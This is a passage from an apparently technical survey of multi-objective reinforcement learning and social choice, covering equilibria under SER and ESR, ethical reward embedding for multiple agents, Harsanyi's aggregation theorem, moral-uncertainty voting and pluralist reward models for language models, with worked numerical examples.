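|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Middle** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Right** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

The row player, called the specialist, wants unequal payoffs and has the utility function p₁² + p₂². The column player, called the balancer, wants equal payoffs and has the utility function p₁ × p₂.

Under SER, each player applies its utility function to the average payoffs. To calculate these averages, score left as −1, middle as 0 and right as 1, and let d be the sum of the two players' average positions. The average payoffs are then (2 − d, 2 + d), which gives these utilities:

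Specialist: (2 − d)² + (2 + d)² = 8 + 2d²

Balancer: (2 − d)(2 + d) = 4 − d²

The balancer can always make d zero by mirroring the specialist's average position, so d would have to be zero in any equilibrium. But the specialist scores 8 when d is zero, and it can score 10 or more by moving to one end, which makes d at least 1 or at most −1. One player can therefore always gain by changing its policy, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

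Players can reach an equilibrium by randomising in many games with this kind of conflict, but not in this one, because the specialist's utility depends on its average position. Tossing a coin between left and right gives the specialist the same average as always playing middle, and it does better by going to one end.

Under ESR, the players apply their utility functions to each round and then average, which turns the game into an ordinary one (specialist's utility first):

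| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Middle** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Right** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium here. In one equilibrium, the balancer always plays middle and the specialist tosses a coin between left and right. The specialist gets a utility of 10 from left or right against middle, but only 8 from middle. The balancer gets 3 from middle against the coin toss, but an average of only 2 from left or right. Neither can gain by switching. Under SER, the same policies give an average payoff of (2, 2), so the specialist's utility is 8, and it could raise this to 10 by always playing left.

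### When an equilibrium exists under SER

If every player uses a weighted sum, SER and ESR agree and an equilibrium always exists. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, prove that this is also true under SER for a much larger class of utility functions, those that are continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two payoff vectors is never worse than the worse of the two:

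u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ min(u(x), u(y)) for any λ between 0 and 1

The proof treats each random policy as a single choice in a larger game with infinitely many choices. A known theorem guarantees an equilibrium in such a game if each player's utility is continuous and is quasiconcave in that player's own choice. The theorem by Ropke and colleagues covers one-shot games with finitely many players and actions, not Markov games in general.

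The balancer's utility function meets this condition, but the specialist's does not, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) each score 16 while an even mixture scores 8. Of the rules for combining objectives discussed earlier, weighted sums, maximin and, when returns are positive, Nash social welfare meet it. A count of thresholds fails because its value changes in jumps, and the sum of S-shaped scores fails because it favours concentrating everything on one person. A designer who chooses either of those two rules for fairness or safety may therefore lose the guarantee of an equilibrium.

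The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Rădulescu and colleagues give another game with the same specialist and balancer that has three equilibria. A game between two specialists can also lack an equilibrium. Ropke and colleagues construct one in which both players use the sum of squares as their utility function. One player scores 4 when their actions match and 1 when they differ, and the other scores the reverse. No pair of fixed actions is stable, and a player with this utility function always does worse by randomising than by taking its better action.

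Players may also disagree about whether to judge averages or single rounds. In an example from Ropke and colleagues, an athlete and a casual visitor share a small gym. The visitor cares about each workout and always runs. The athlete wants a balance of cardio and strength over many workouts, and gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting while the visitor runs. In the game's only equilibrium, the athlete divides the time equally between them and averages (2.5, 2.5), for a utility of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. A designer who applied ESR to both people would wrongly conclude that the athlete is happy to always run or always lift, for a utility of 4.

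A shared signal can sometimes stabilise a game that has no Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. Suppose the coordinator in the (Im)balancing act tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the specialist to play left or right, and always tells the balancer to play middle. If the specialist judges its average payoff separately for each recommendation, it scores 10 either way. The balancer doesn't see the coin, so it averages over both outcomes and gets (2, 2), the best it can get.

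This arrangement works only if each signal lasts long enough. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of an electricity price that holds for an hour or more while appliances make a decision every ten minutes. If the specialist's owner averages over many signals, the specialist is back at 8 and would rather always play left. (Their own example recommends left 75% of the time. The balancer could then raise its score from 3.75 to 4 by randomising between middle and right, but their definition considers only switches to a single action.)

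### The Pareto-Nash equilibrium

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, use a weaker concept, the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require utility functions. In this equilibrium, no agent can improve one of its objectives by changing only its own policy without worsening another of its objectives. They prove that every finite Markov game with reward vectors and a fixed number of steps has such an equilibrium.

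To find a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, the designer gives each agent a positive weight on every objective. Each agent's reward is then a single weighted sum, so the weighted game has a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could improve one objective without worsening another, it could also raise its weighted sum, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of the weighted game is therefore also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

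The converse is also true. When the other agents' policies stay fixed, the average returns that one agent can reach form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Every Pareto-optimal point of a polytope maximizes the weighted sum of the objectives for some strictly positive weights. If each agent's objectives are weighted this way, the agents' policies are a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game.

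This doesn't contradict the result for the (Im)balancing act. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium requires only that some weights would make each agent content, whereas the specialist has a particular utility function that no weighted sum reproduces. The two payoffs in that game always add up to 4, so neither player can raise one without lowering the other. Every pair of policies is therefore a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, and the concept can't be used to predict what the players will do.

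The concept is not much more informative for the commuters, because the train is always cheaper and slower than the taxi, so all four combinations qualify. For X to take the taxi and Y the train, for example, X must be willing to pay at least 0.75 to save a minute, and Y must be willing to pay no more than 0.25. The concept does exclude wasteful choices, such as a taxi that costs more and takes longer. A designer still needs the weights to predict or choose an outcome, and even then the weighted game may have several equilibria.

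The advantage of weighted sums is that agents can explore before anyone has chosen the weights. Lin and colleagues describe an algorithm that first sends the agents wherever its learned model of the environment is still uncertain, then uses the model to calculate an equilibrium for any weights a user supplies. The theory assumes that one learner chooses all agents' actions during exploration. It also assumes that equilibria can be computed exactly, which is probably impractical in large games.

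They tested the algorithm in four two-agent environments, including neighbouring traffic lights and a negotiation. For 60 random choices of weights, they measured how much an agent could gain if it alone changed its policy. The average gain was smallest with their algorithm in all four environments. The algorithm reached important but hard-to-find states in 30–48% of training episodes, compared with less than 0.05% for methods without its exploration reward. When they made those states easy to reach, the advantage disappeared, so the advantage seems to come from better exploration.

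### Ethical embedding for several agents

Another way to choose the weights is to decide beforehand that ethics has priority. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) extend their ethical embedding to several agents in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*. Each agent has its own task, but all receive the same ethical rewards for the same actions and have the same ethical weight.

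The guarantee requires each agent to have a policy that, whatever the others do, is ethically best and, among ethical policies, best for the agent's own task. A large enough weight then makes this policy the agent's best choice regardless of what the others do, so agents can learn separately. If the policy is strictly best, there is no unethical equilibrium. By contrast, the penalty for betraying cooperators in the previous section could not rule out mutual defection.

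The procedure reduces the problem to a series of single-agent ones:

1. Give all agents but one arbitrary policies, and find the remaining agent's best policy when ethics ranks above its task. Do this for each agent in turn.
2. Give all agents but one the ethical policies from step 1, and calculate the remaining agent's ethical weight with the single-agent method. Do this for each agent in turn.
3. Use the largest of these weights for everyone.

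Step 2 considers only ethical partners, so the procedure also needs any weight that is large enough with ethical partners to be large enough with any others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind duties that a few agents can fulfil for everyone, such as rescuing a child from a shallow pond. An agent is most tempted to leave the rescue to somebody else when the others are already willing to help.

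The condition fails in the stag hunt. A hunter whose partner hunts the stag already gains by joining in, so it needs no ethical reward to cooperate. If the partner hunts hares, the hunter loses 1 point by cooperating, so a penalty for hunting hares must be greater than 1. A weight calculated only with cooperative partners would be too small.

The test case is a game where two agents gather apples on a small grid. Each needs 10 apples to survive, and Agent 2 gets any apple they both reach at the same time. They can also donate apples to a shared box or take apples from it. An agent loses a point at every step while it has fewer than 10 apples, gains a point for each apple it gathers and loses one for each apple it donates. The ethical reward is −1 for taking an apple from the box while holding 10 or more, and 0.7 for donating a surplus apple when the box has room.

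When the box holds five apples, Agent 1 needs an ethical weight of 2.6 and Agent 2 needs 1.6, so both receive 2.6. A donation then earns 0.7 × 2.6 − 1 = 0.82 points. The weight is 2.2 for a box of one apple and 1.9 for a box of fifteen. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the agents with separate Q-learning and ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each box size.

| Training | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples left in box | Both survive |
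|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% |
| Ethical reward, box holds 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Ethical reward, box holds 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 100% |
| Ethical reward, box holds 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% |

A box that holds a single apple is enough to keep both agents alive. Larger boxes make the agents more equal, but mostly by leaving more apples unused. With the largest box, both agents have fewer apples than with the smallest, and about 15 apples are unused at the end.

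Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also say that the size of the donation reward doesn't matter, so 2.34 would lead to the same behaviour as 0.7. This appears to be wrong. When the box is full, an agent with plenty of apples can take one out, for an ethical penalty of 1, and put it back on the next move. With a discount factor of 0.8, that earns −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44 with the original reward but −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87 with the larger one. With a large ethical weight, agents would then learn to move apples in and out of the box. The guarantee doesn't cover this game, because an agent can earn more praise by first breaking the rule.

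### An approximate version for large environments

The agents in this game distinguished only 18,432 states, to keep the calculation manageable. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, in which agents may see only part of their surroundings.

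Neural networks first learn a joint policy with a lexicographic method that puts ethics above the agents' own tasks. A binary search then looks for a low weight on ethics, because a very large one can prevent agents from learning their own tasks. If agents trained on the weighted sum behave less ethically than under the first policy, the next weight is higher; otherwise it is lower. Searching between 0 and 16 to within 0.5, for example, takes five rounds.

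Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested two versions of the game and report that agents learned beneficent behaviour that keeps the whole population alive. The survival rates in the table above come from the earlier, exact method and don't apply to this approximate one, which also has a weaker guarantee. Its neural networks may not reach an equilibrium, and a training run that fails by chance can send the search towards a higher weight than necessary. The method aims only for a weighted game with at least one ethical equilibrium, so agents might still settle on a different equilibrium.

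### Telling cycling from convergence

Learners in a game without an equilibrium may keep changing their policies indefinitely. Rădulescu and colleagues trained pairs of learners on the (Im)balancing act for 10,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. By the end the learners hardly ever explored at random, yet they kept moving among a few combinations of actions, mostly left with right, right with left, and middle with middle. A graph averaged over all runs can hide these changes, because runs at different points in the cycle cancel out.

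A large spread between runs is a warning sign of cycling, but not proof. In the game with three equilibria, the learners were at one of the three about 95% of the time late in training, but different runs reached different ones. A designer can check for cycling by plotting how often each combination of actions occurs within a single run, for example over the last 100 rounds. If each run is steady but different runs settle on different combinations, the game probably has several equilibria. If a single run keeps leaving combinations and returning to them, it is probably cycling.

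A more direct test is to save the policies at intervals, freeze all agents but one and train that agent against the others, as Littman did with his soccer players. If training is converging, the amount an agent can gain this way shrinks towards zero. This can't happen in the (Im)balancing act, because whatever the two policies are, at least one player can gain two thirds of a point or more. The test also works when the policies have stopped changing before reaching an equilibrium because the learning rate fell.

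Researchers should measure these gains with the owners' actual utility functions. Lin and colleagues propose a measure that is zero when no agent can improve all its objectives at once. For the (Im)balancing act it is zero throughout the cycle, so training would wrongly appear to have converged. It is also zero for an agent that receives (0, 0) when it could have had (1, 0).

If the gains stay large, the designer should check whether the owners judge long-run averages. If some of them care about single rounds, training their agents for SER is a mistake, and correcting it may also give the game an equilibrium. If they all judge averages, longer training won't help if the game has no equilibrium. The designer could instead introduce a signal that lasts long enough for the owners to judge results under it, or have the owners agree on a joint policy and bind their agents to it.

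## Combining the objectives of different people

Owners who want to bind their agents to a joint policy first have to agree on one. The same problem arises when a single agent serves several people, such as a household robot or a chatbot with millions of users. Even if each person has a clear utility function, someone still has to combine those functions.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known result on this problem comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He proved that under fairly mild assumptions the combined ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the assumptions roughly as follows:

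- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- So do the preferences of the "social observer", the person or institution that ranks options for the group.
- The observer respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

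Then there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that the observer ranks lotteries by

W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where Uᵢ is person i's utility. Skalse and Abate's theorem also ends in a weighted sum, but theirs is about what a Markov reward can express. Harsanyi's is about what a rational observer may prefer, with or without a reward.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Applied to Ana and Ben, it compares two coin tosses. In one, both farmers get a good harvest on heads and neither does on tails. In the other, only Ana gets one on heads and only Ben on tails. Each farmer has a 50% chance of a good harvest either way, so both are indifferent, and the observer must be too. Since the observer obeys the axioms, this means

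½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(Ana only) + ½W(Ben only)

If W(neither) is zero, W(both) = W(Ana only) + W(Ben only). When only Ana's harvest is at stake, the observer has to rank lotteries as she does, so W(Ana only) is a multiple of her utility. Likewise, W(Ben only) is a multiple of Ben's utility, and the two multipliers are the weights.

The proof also shows that a critic has to reject the idea that two options are equally good when everyone affected is indifferent between them. Someone who thinks it is worse for one farmer to prosper while the other fails than for both to share the same fate will prefer the first coin toss, even though both farmers are indifferent. Applying maximin to single runs also favors the first toss, since with harvests of 10 or nothing it gives that toss an average score of 5 and the second a score of 0.

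### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's assumptions allow any positive weights, even ones that count Ana a hundred times as much as Ben. The weights also mean nothing until somebody fixes the scale of each utility function, as with Ben's harvest in sacks. An engineer who has only a separately scaled reward for each person therefore can't tell which weights would make everyone count equally.

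Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how to get equal weights by adding the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This works only if Ana's well-being can be compared with Ben's. In another argument by Harsanyi, the observer imagines an equal chance of being anyone in the group and so averages their utilities. Mongin and Pivato point out that this average has the same problem, since rescaling the utilities can turn equal weights into any others. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximin instead.

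Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem describe choices between lotteries and needn't measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with well-being levels of 5 and 5 then have a total utility of 4.47, while levels of 10 and 0 give 3.16, so the sum of utilities favours equality even though total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem remains important because it links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. The sum gives priority to the worse-off if it is right for each person to be cautious with their own well-being, and is plain utilitarianism if it is right to be neutral about risk.

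The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance of a wet year and Ben thinks there is a 60% chance of a dry one. Under a water scheme, Ana gains 20 and Ben loses 25 in a wet year, and the reverse happens in a dry year. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both want the scheme, but together they lose 5 in either kind of year. Mongin and Pivato call this spurious unanimity, because the farmers agree on the scheme only because they disagree about the weather. They report that when two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no observer can satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto principle, except when the two never agree on anything.

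In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) suggests applying one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own, to everybody's utilities. This is sensible if the agent forecasts the weather better than the farmers do. It also means the agent may refuse a plan that both farmers asked for.

### The objection from fairness

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a weighted sum of utilities misses the fairness of a coin toss, just as ESR can. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine that would help Ana and Ben equally. With equal weights, the observer is indifferent between giving it to Ana and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake", and he concluded that the observer shouldn't have to obey the axioms.

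Harsanyi replied that society should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen answered that this assumes the answer, since the example is meant to test whether those standards are rational. Harsanyi's better reply was that a "great lottery of life" has already decided who is Ana and who is Ben. Anyone who looks at the choice from before that lottery has the same chance of getting the medicine with or without the coin toss. Grant and colleagues (2010), cited by Mongin and Pivato, respond that a lottery over who one is and a lottery over what happens need not follow the same axioms.

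The reply is hard to accept on Ben's behalf, because it would equally excuse a hospital that favoured Ana every time. But in an exact tie, the designer can have the agent toss a coin and still maximise the weighted sum. The disagreement matters more if the medicine helps Ana 1% more than Ben. An agent that maximises the sum will then always give it to her, so a designer who wants Ben to have a chance must choose a different objective.

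### People who discount at different rates

A different problem arises when people disagree about how much the future matters. Pitis illustrates it with an agent that either works or plays each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value lies mostly in the near term. Work gives a reward of 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent discounts each objective at that objective's rate and adds the results, as Harsanyi's theorem suggests.

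| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

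Pitis proves that this problem is general. The combined preferences should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, and they should be dynamically consistent, meaning that what the agent prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer when tomorrow comes. If people may have any discount factors and everyone's preferences count, no Markov reward for the group can meet all these conditions. (Mongin and Pivato mention a related theorem about discount rates by Jackson and Yariv from 2014.)

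The reason is visible in the weights. Seen from today, tomorrow's values count as

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂

but an agent that starts afresh tomorrow with its old weights will maximise w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The two can rank plans differently unless γ₁ = γ₂.

Imposing one discount factor on everybody would restore consistency, but it would not improve the result in this example. Play earns more per day than work, so with any common discount factor the best policy is to play forever. Lowering the weight on play enough would make the agent work forever. Neither change produces the plan worth 3.20, because the agent can follow that plan only if it remembers having played.

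Pitis fixes this by letting the weights change with the history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play first scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, which takes much less memory than storing everything it has done.

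The repair also raises ethical problems. The theorem doesn't determine the group's overall discount factor, and Pitis stresses that choosing it is a normative question. More seriously, the first day's preferences now govern all later days. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3% of the weight on work. If play were Ben's objective and work Ana's, a household robot would please Ben on the first day and then serve Ana almost exclusively. Ben's preferences on the first day support this arrangement, but he might no longer want it two weeks later.

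Pitis therefore proposes to make old weights count for less over time. After each step, the agent computes its new weights by adding η times the weights it has carried forward to 1 − η times people's present weights. He tests this on a version of the example in which people gradually come to value an occasional day of play. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 when judged by people's preferences on the first day. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for the first five days and scores 2.635. In this example, giving some weight to later preferences thus lowers the value judged by first-day preferences only slightly.

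### Voting among moral theories

Moral theories can disagree as people do, and they are even harder to put on a common scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents that act on several theories at once. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the designer gives to its being right. If the rewards were simply weighted by credence, a theory with much larger rewards would dominate. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore compare two voting schemes meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards.

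In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions over a whole run. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The theories' voting policies learn to vote strategically, as players in a game against each other.

Variance voting removes the strategy by calculating the votes directly. The agent chooses the action that maximises

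Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, Qᵢ is its estimated return for the action, μᵢ is its average over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how much its estimates typically differ between actions. This is a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ. The scheme thus supplies the common scale that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, by assuming that every theory cares equally about a typical decision.

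The tests were small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it to a track with one person. A utilitarian theory counts all harm, while a deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Other versions add a compromise between the best options under each theory, or a "doomsday" action that is extremely bad under both.

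| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| More people in the trolley's path | No effect in a single dilemma | Agent diverts the trolley more readily |
| Compromise available | Never chosen, apart from minor artefacts | Chosen when credences are close |
| Doomsday action added | No effect | Changes the choice between the other two actions |

Nash voting ignores the number of people because both theories use their whole voting budget on a single decision. The theory with the higher credence then wins, even if the other has far more at stake. When each run contained two dilemmas and the seriousness of the second was unknown in advance, the theories saved some votes, and the number of people began to affect the outcome. Strategic voting also explains why the compromise isn't chosen, since a theory with enough votes to get its preferred option gains nothing by voting for another.

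Variance voting has a less obvious flaw, which is that adding an action no theory favours can change the agent's choice. Suppose every dilemma has ten people in the trolley's path, and the utilitarian theory has a credence of 75%. With two actions, the two theories' votes are equally strong before weighting by credence, so the agent diverts the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman then add the doomsday action, which they score at −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. This widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and ten becomes relatively small. Before weighting, the deontological vote against diverting is now more than three times as strong as the utilitarian vote in favour. That is enough to outweigh the utilitarian theory's higher credence, so the agent lets the ten people die. Deleting actions that no theory favours would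 fix this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to do it in general.

Some such flaw is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that if a deterministic voting rule respects unanimity and ignores irrelevant options, one voter must be a dictator. Variance voting respects unanimity, but irrelevant options can change its result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but can violate unanimity, though they haven't proved it. For a one-off decision with very unequal stakes, variance voting seems safer if someone checks the list of actions for absurd ones. The evidence comes from toy problems with hand-written rewards, and Nash voting was often unstable in training even on these.

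### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers of language models usually fit one reward model to comparisons made by many people. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh object that this reduces real disagreement to a single majority compromise. However, the compromise isn't always what the majority wants.

The usual reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that the probability of preferring answer x to answer y is

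P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rₓ − r_y)))

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the developer shows each pair equally often. The table gives the results for each pair per 100 raters.

| Answer | Wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 against B, 60 against C | 1.24 |
| B | 40 against A, 100 against C | 1.55 |
| C | 40 against A, 0 against B | 0 |

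A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest reward. This happens because fitting the model makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the answers by total wins. This is the same ranking the Borda count gives, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every alternative ranked below it.

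The Borda winner may well be the better answer here, since 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But the developer never chose this rule, and it has the same weakness as variance voting. Without C, which everyone ranks below B, A would win 60 to 40. The result can also change if the developer shows some pairs more often than others.

Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each group and maximise the lowest score, a rule called maximin. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. It protects minorities better, but preference comparisons don't contain all the information it needs. Suppose the majority's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 2 and 1. Maximin chooses B. Adding 5 to all the minority's rewards leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, but maximin now chooses A, so somebody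 has to decide how well off each group is to begin with. Adding constants doesn't change which option has the highest sum of rewards, though that choice does depend on each group's scale.

Softer rules have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Vamplew and colleagues describe the generalised Gini function, which sorts people's returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones larger weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Ana and Ben's equal division, (4, 4), scores 4 and (10, 0) scores 3. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the equal division still scores 4, but (10, 0) scores 4.5. Training on such non-linear rules usually takes a lot of computation because every change of rule requires retraining. Shapira and colleagues reduce the computation by turning the problem into a series of weighted sums. Another version of their method combines policies already trained for individual objectives,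 with almost no further training.

### When the majority goes round in a circle

Sometimes no assignment of rewards can agree with the majority. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers as follows:

- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: B, C, A
- Group 3: C, A, B

If two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no reward can match all three majorities, because it would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. Each answer has the same number of wins, so the fitted model gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Training an agent on this reward therefore favors none of the three answers.

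In the game-based methods that Cai and colleagues review, two players each propose an answer, and a randomly chosen person picks the winner. The table gives the row player's chance of winning, with a tie counted as half a win.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose a player proposes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent who always proposes A wins with probability ½ + (b − c)/6, which is more than half if b > c. Likewise, always proposing B wins more than half the time if c > a, and always proposing C does if a > b. A policy that nobody can beat must therefore have b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b, so each probability is one third.

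Small changes in group sizes affect the two approaches very differently. If Group 1 grows to 36% of people and the others shrink to 32% each, A has slightly more wins than B or C. An agent that maximises the fitted reward then always answers A, although 64% of people prefer C to A. In the game, the probabilities change only to 36% for A, 28% for B and 36% for C. The game's policy is more stable, but it has to randomise, which people may not accept.

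Another option, which Shapira and colleagues describe, is to learn a set of reward functions instead of one. They call the set calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that favour the first matches the share of people who do. The method needs no information about who belongs to which group. With the three equal groups, the only calibrated set has one reward function for each ranking, all weighted equally, and it reproduces the two-thirds majorities exactly. A chatbot could draw one of the functions at random or show users several answers.

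With a 60–40 split, the methods all give different results.

| Method | Result when 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A |
|---|---|
| One reward model | Always B |
| Two-player game | Always A |
| Random draw from a calibrated set | A for 60% of requests, B for 40% |
| Separate policy for each group | A for the majority, B for the minority |

### A separate policy for each group

The last row of the table looks like the best solution because everybody gets their favourite answer, but it requires a way to find the groups. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people roughly agree on what each value means but weigh the values differently. Their algorithm therefore learns one reward vector for the whole society and a set of weights for each group.

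People compare pairs of runs, saying which better promotes each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, adjusts the reward vector and the weights, and repeats. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes the weights as input, and people compare runs from that policy. The algorithm selects for groups whose weights predict their members' choices well and that differ clearly from one another.

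Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated people in two environments. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The other is the driving grid with pedestrians and bumpy ground from the work on ethical weights. They compared the algorithm with an earlier method that doesn't look for groups during training, and with a version of their own algorithm that collects all the answers in advance. The percentages show how many of people's overall preferences were predicted correctly by the weights of the group they were placed in.

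| | Firefighters | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found by the new algorithm | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Correct predictions, new algorithm | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Correct predictions, earlier method | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Correct predictions, questions in advance | 91.5% | 77.1% |

In the firefighting task (last row), the version with questions asked in advance predicted over 90% of preferences, yet policies trained on its rewards were incompetent. Predicting how people compare old runs is evidently not enough, because training leads the agent to situations those runs didn't cover.

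The new algorithm's policies were much better but not perfect. In the firefighting task, 47% of the groups' policies were exactly on the researchers' reference Pareto front, and most of the others were close to it. Sometimes two groups with different weights got the same policy. All the simulated people used weighted sums, which made them easier to model than people who care about thresholds or change their priorities with the situation.

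Separate policies are practical for a chatbot that answers one person at a time, but they don't help Ana and Ben, who share one channel, or a town that shares one reservoir. Even a private assistant can affect outsiders. If one group of drivers cares less about safety than the others, giving that group its own policy satisfies those drivers but puts pedestrians at greater risk, and the pedestrians may belong to another group or to none.

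### Who should choose the rule

When people must share one policy, the remaining disagreement is about who chooses the rule for combining their objectives. The designer could choose it, but Vamplew and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a utility function in advance that represents all parties. They expect such attempts to reflect average preferences and neglect minorities. They propose instead training a set of Pareto-optimal policies and letting the people affected choose one by consultation or a vote. They admit that this takes time and has the known limits of voting.

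Ecoffet and Lehman allow the credences to come from either the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people concerned. A company that sets the credences itself decides a moral question for its users, but the outcome of a survey depends on who is asked. Vamplew and colleagues see the same weakness in PRISM, a dataset built to collect feedback on language models from a wider range of people. It records how important each participant considers qualities such as safety and creativity, but it is entirely in English and its participants were online workers.

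Another possibility is to infer the rule from past decisions. Shapira and colleagues calculate how many decisions this would take if the rule belongs to a family of weighted means. Inferring the rule could suit a charity that is content with how it has allocated its money so far. It is riskier for a hospital or a court, because a learned rule will reproduce any unfairness in the old decisions.

Shapira and colleagues also propose delaying the choice of rule for as long as possible. They construct a small portfolio of policies such that, for every rule in a wide range, at least one policy is close to the best. Officials can then compare a few concrete options without first committing to a definition of social welfare. This seems the most workable approach for something like a reservoir, because a town council can judge flood risks and electricity bills more easily than an exponent in a formula.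 The designer still decides which objectives and rules the portfolio covers, so the people affected need a way to object to those choices too.

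## Testing the trained behaviour

A town council can choose sensibly between policies for its reservoir only if somebody has measured what each policy does. Training scores are a poor guide because they are usually averages of whatever the algorithm was maximising. Somebody who must accept or reject a trained system could instead take these steps:

1. Before seeing any results, set a limit for each objective and decide whether it applies to every run or only to the average.
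2. Give the same test to an agent trained on the task alone. If that agent also passes, the test is too easy.
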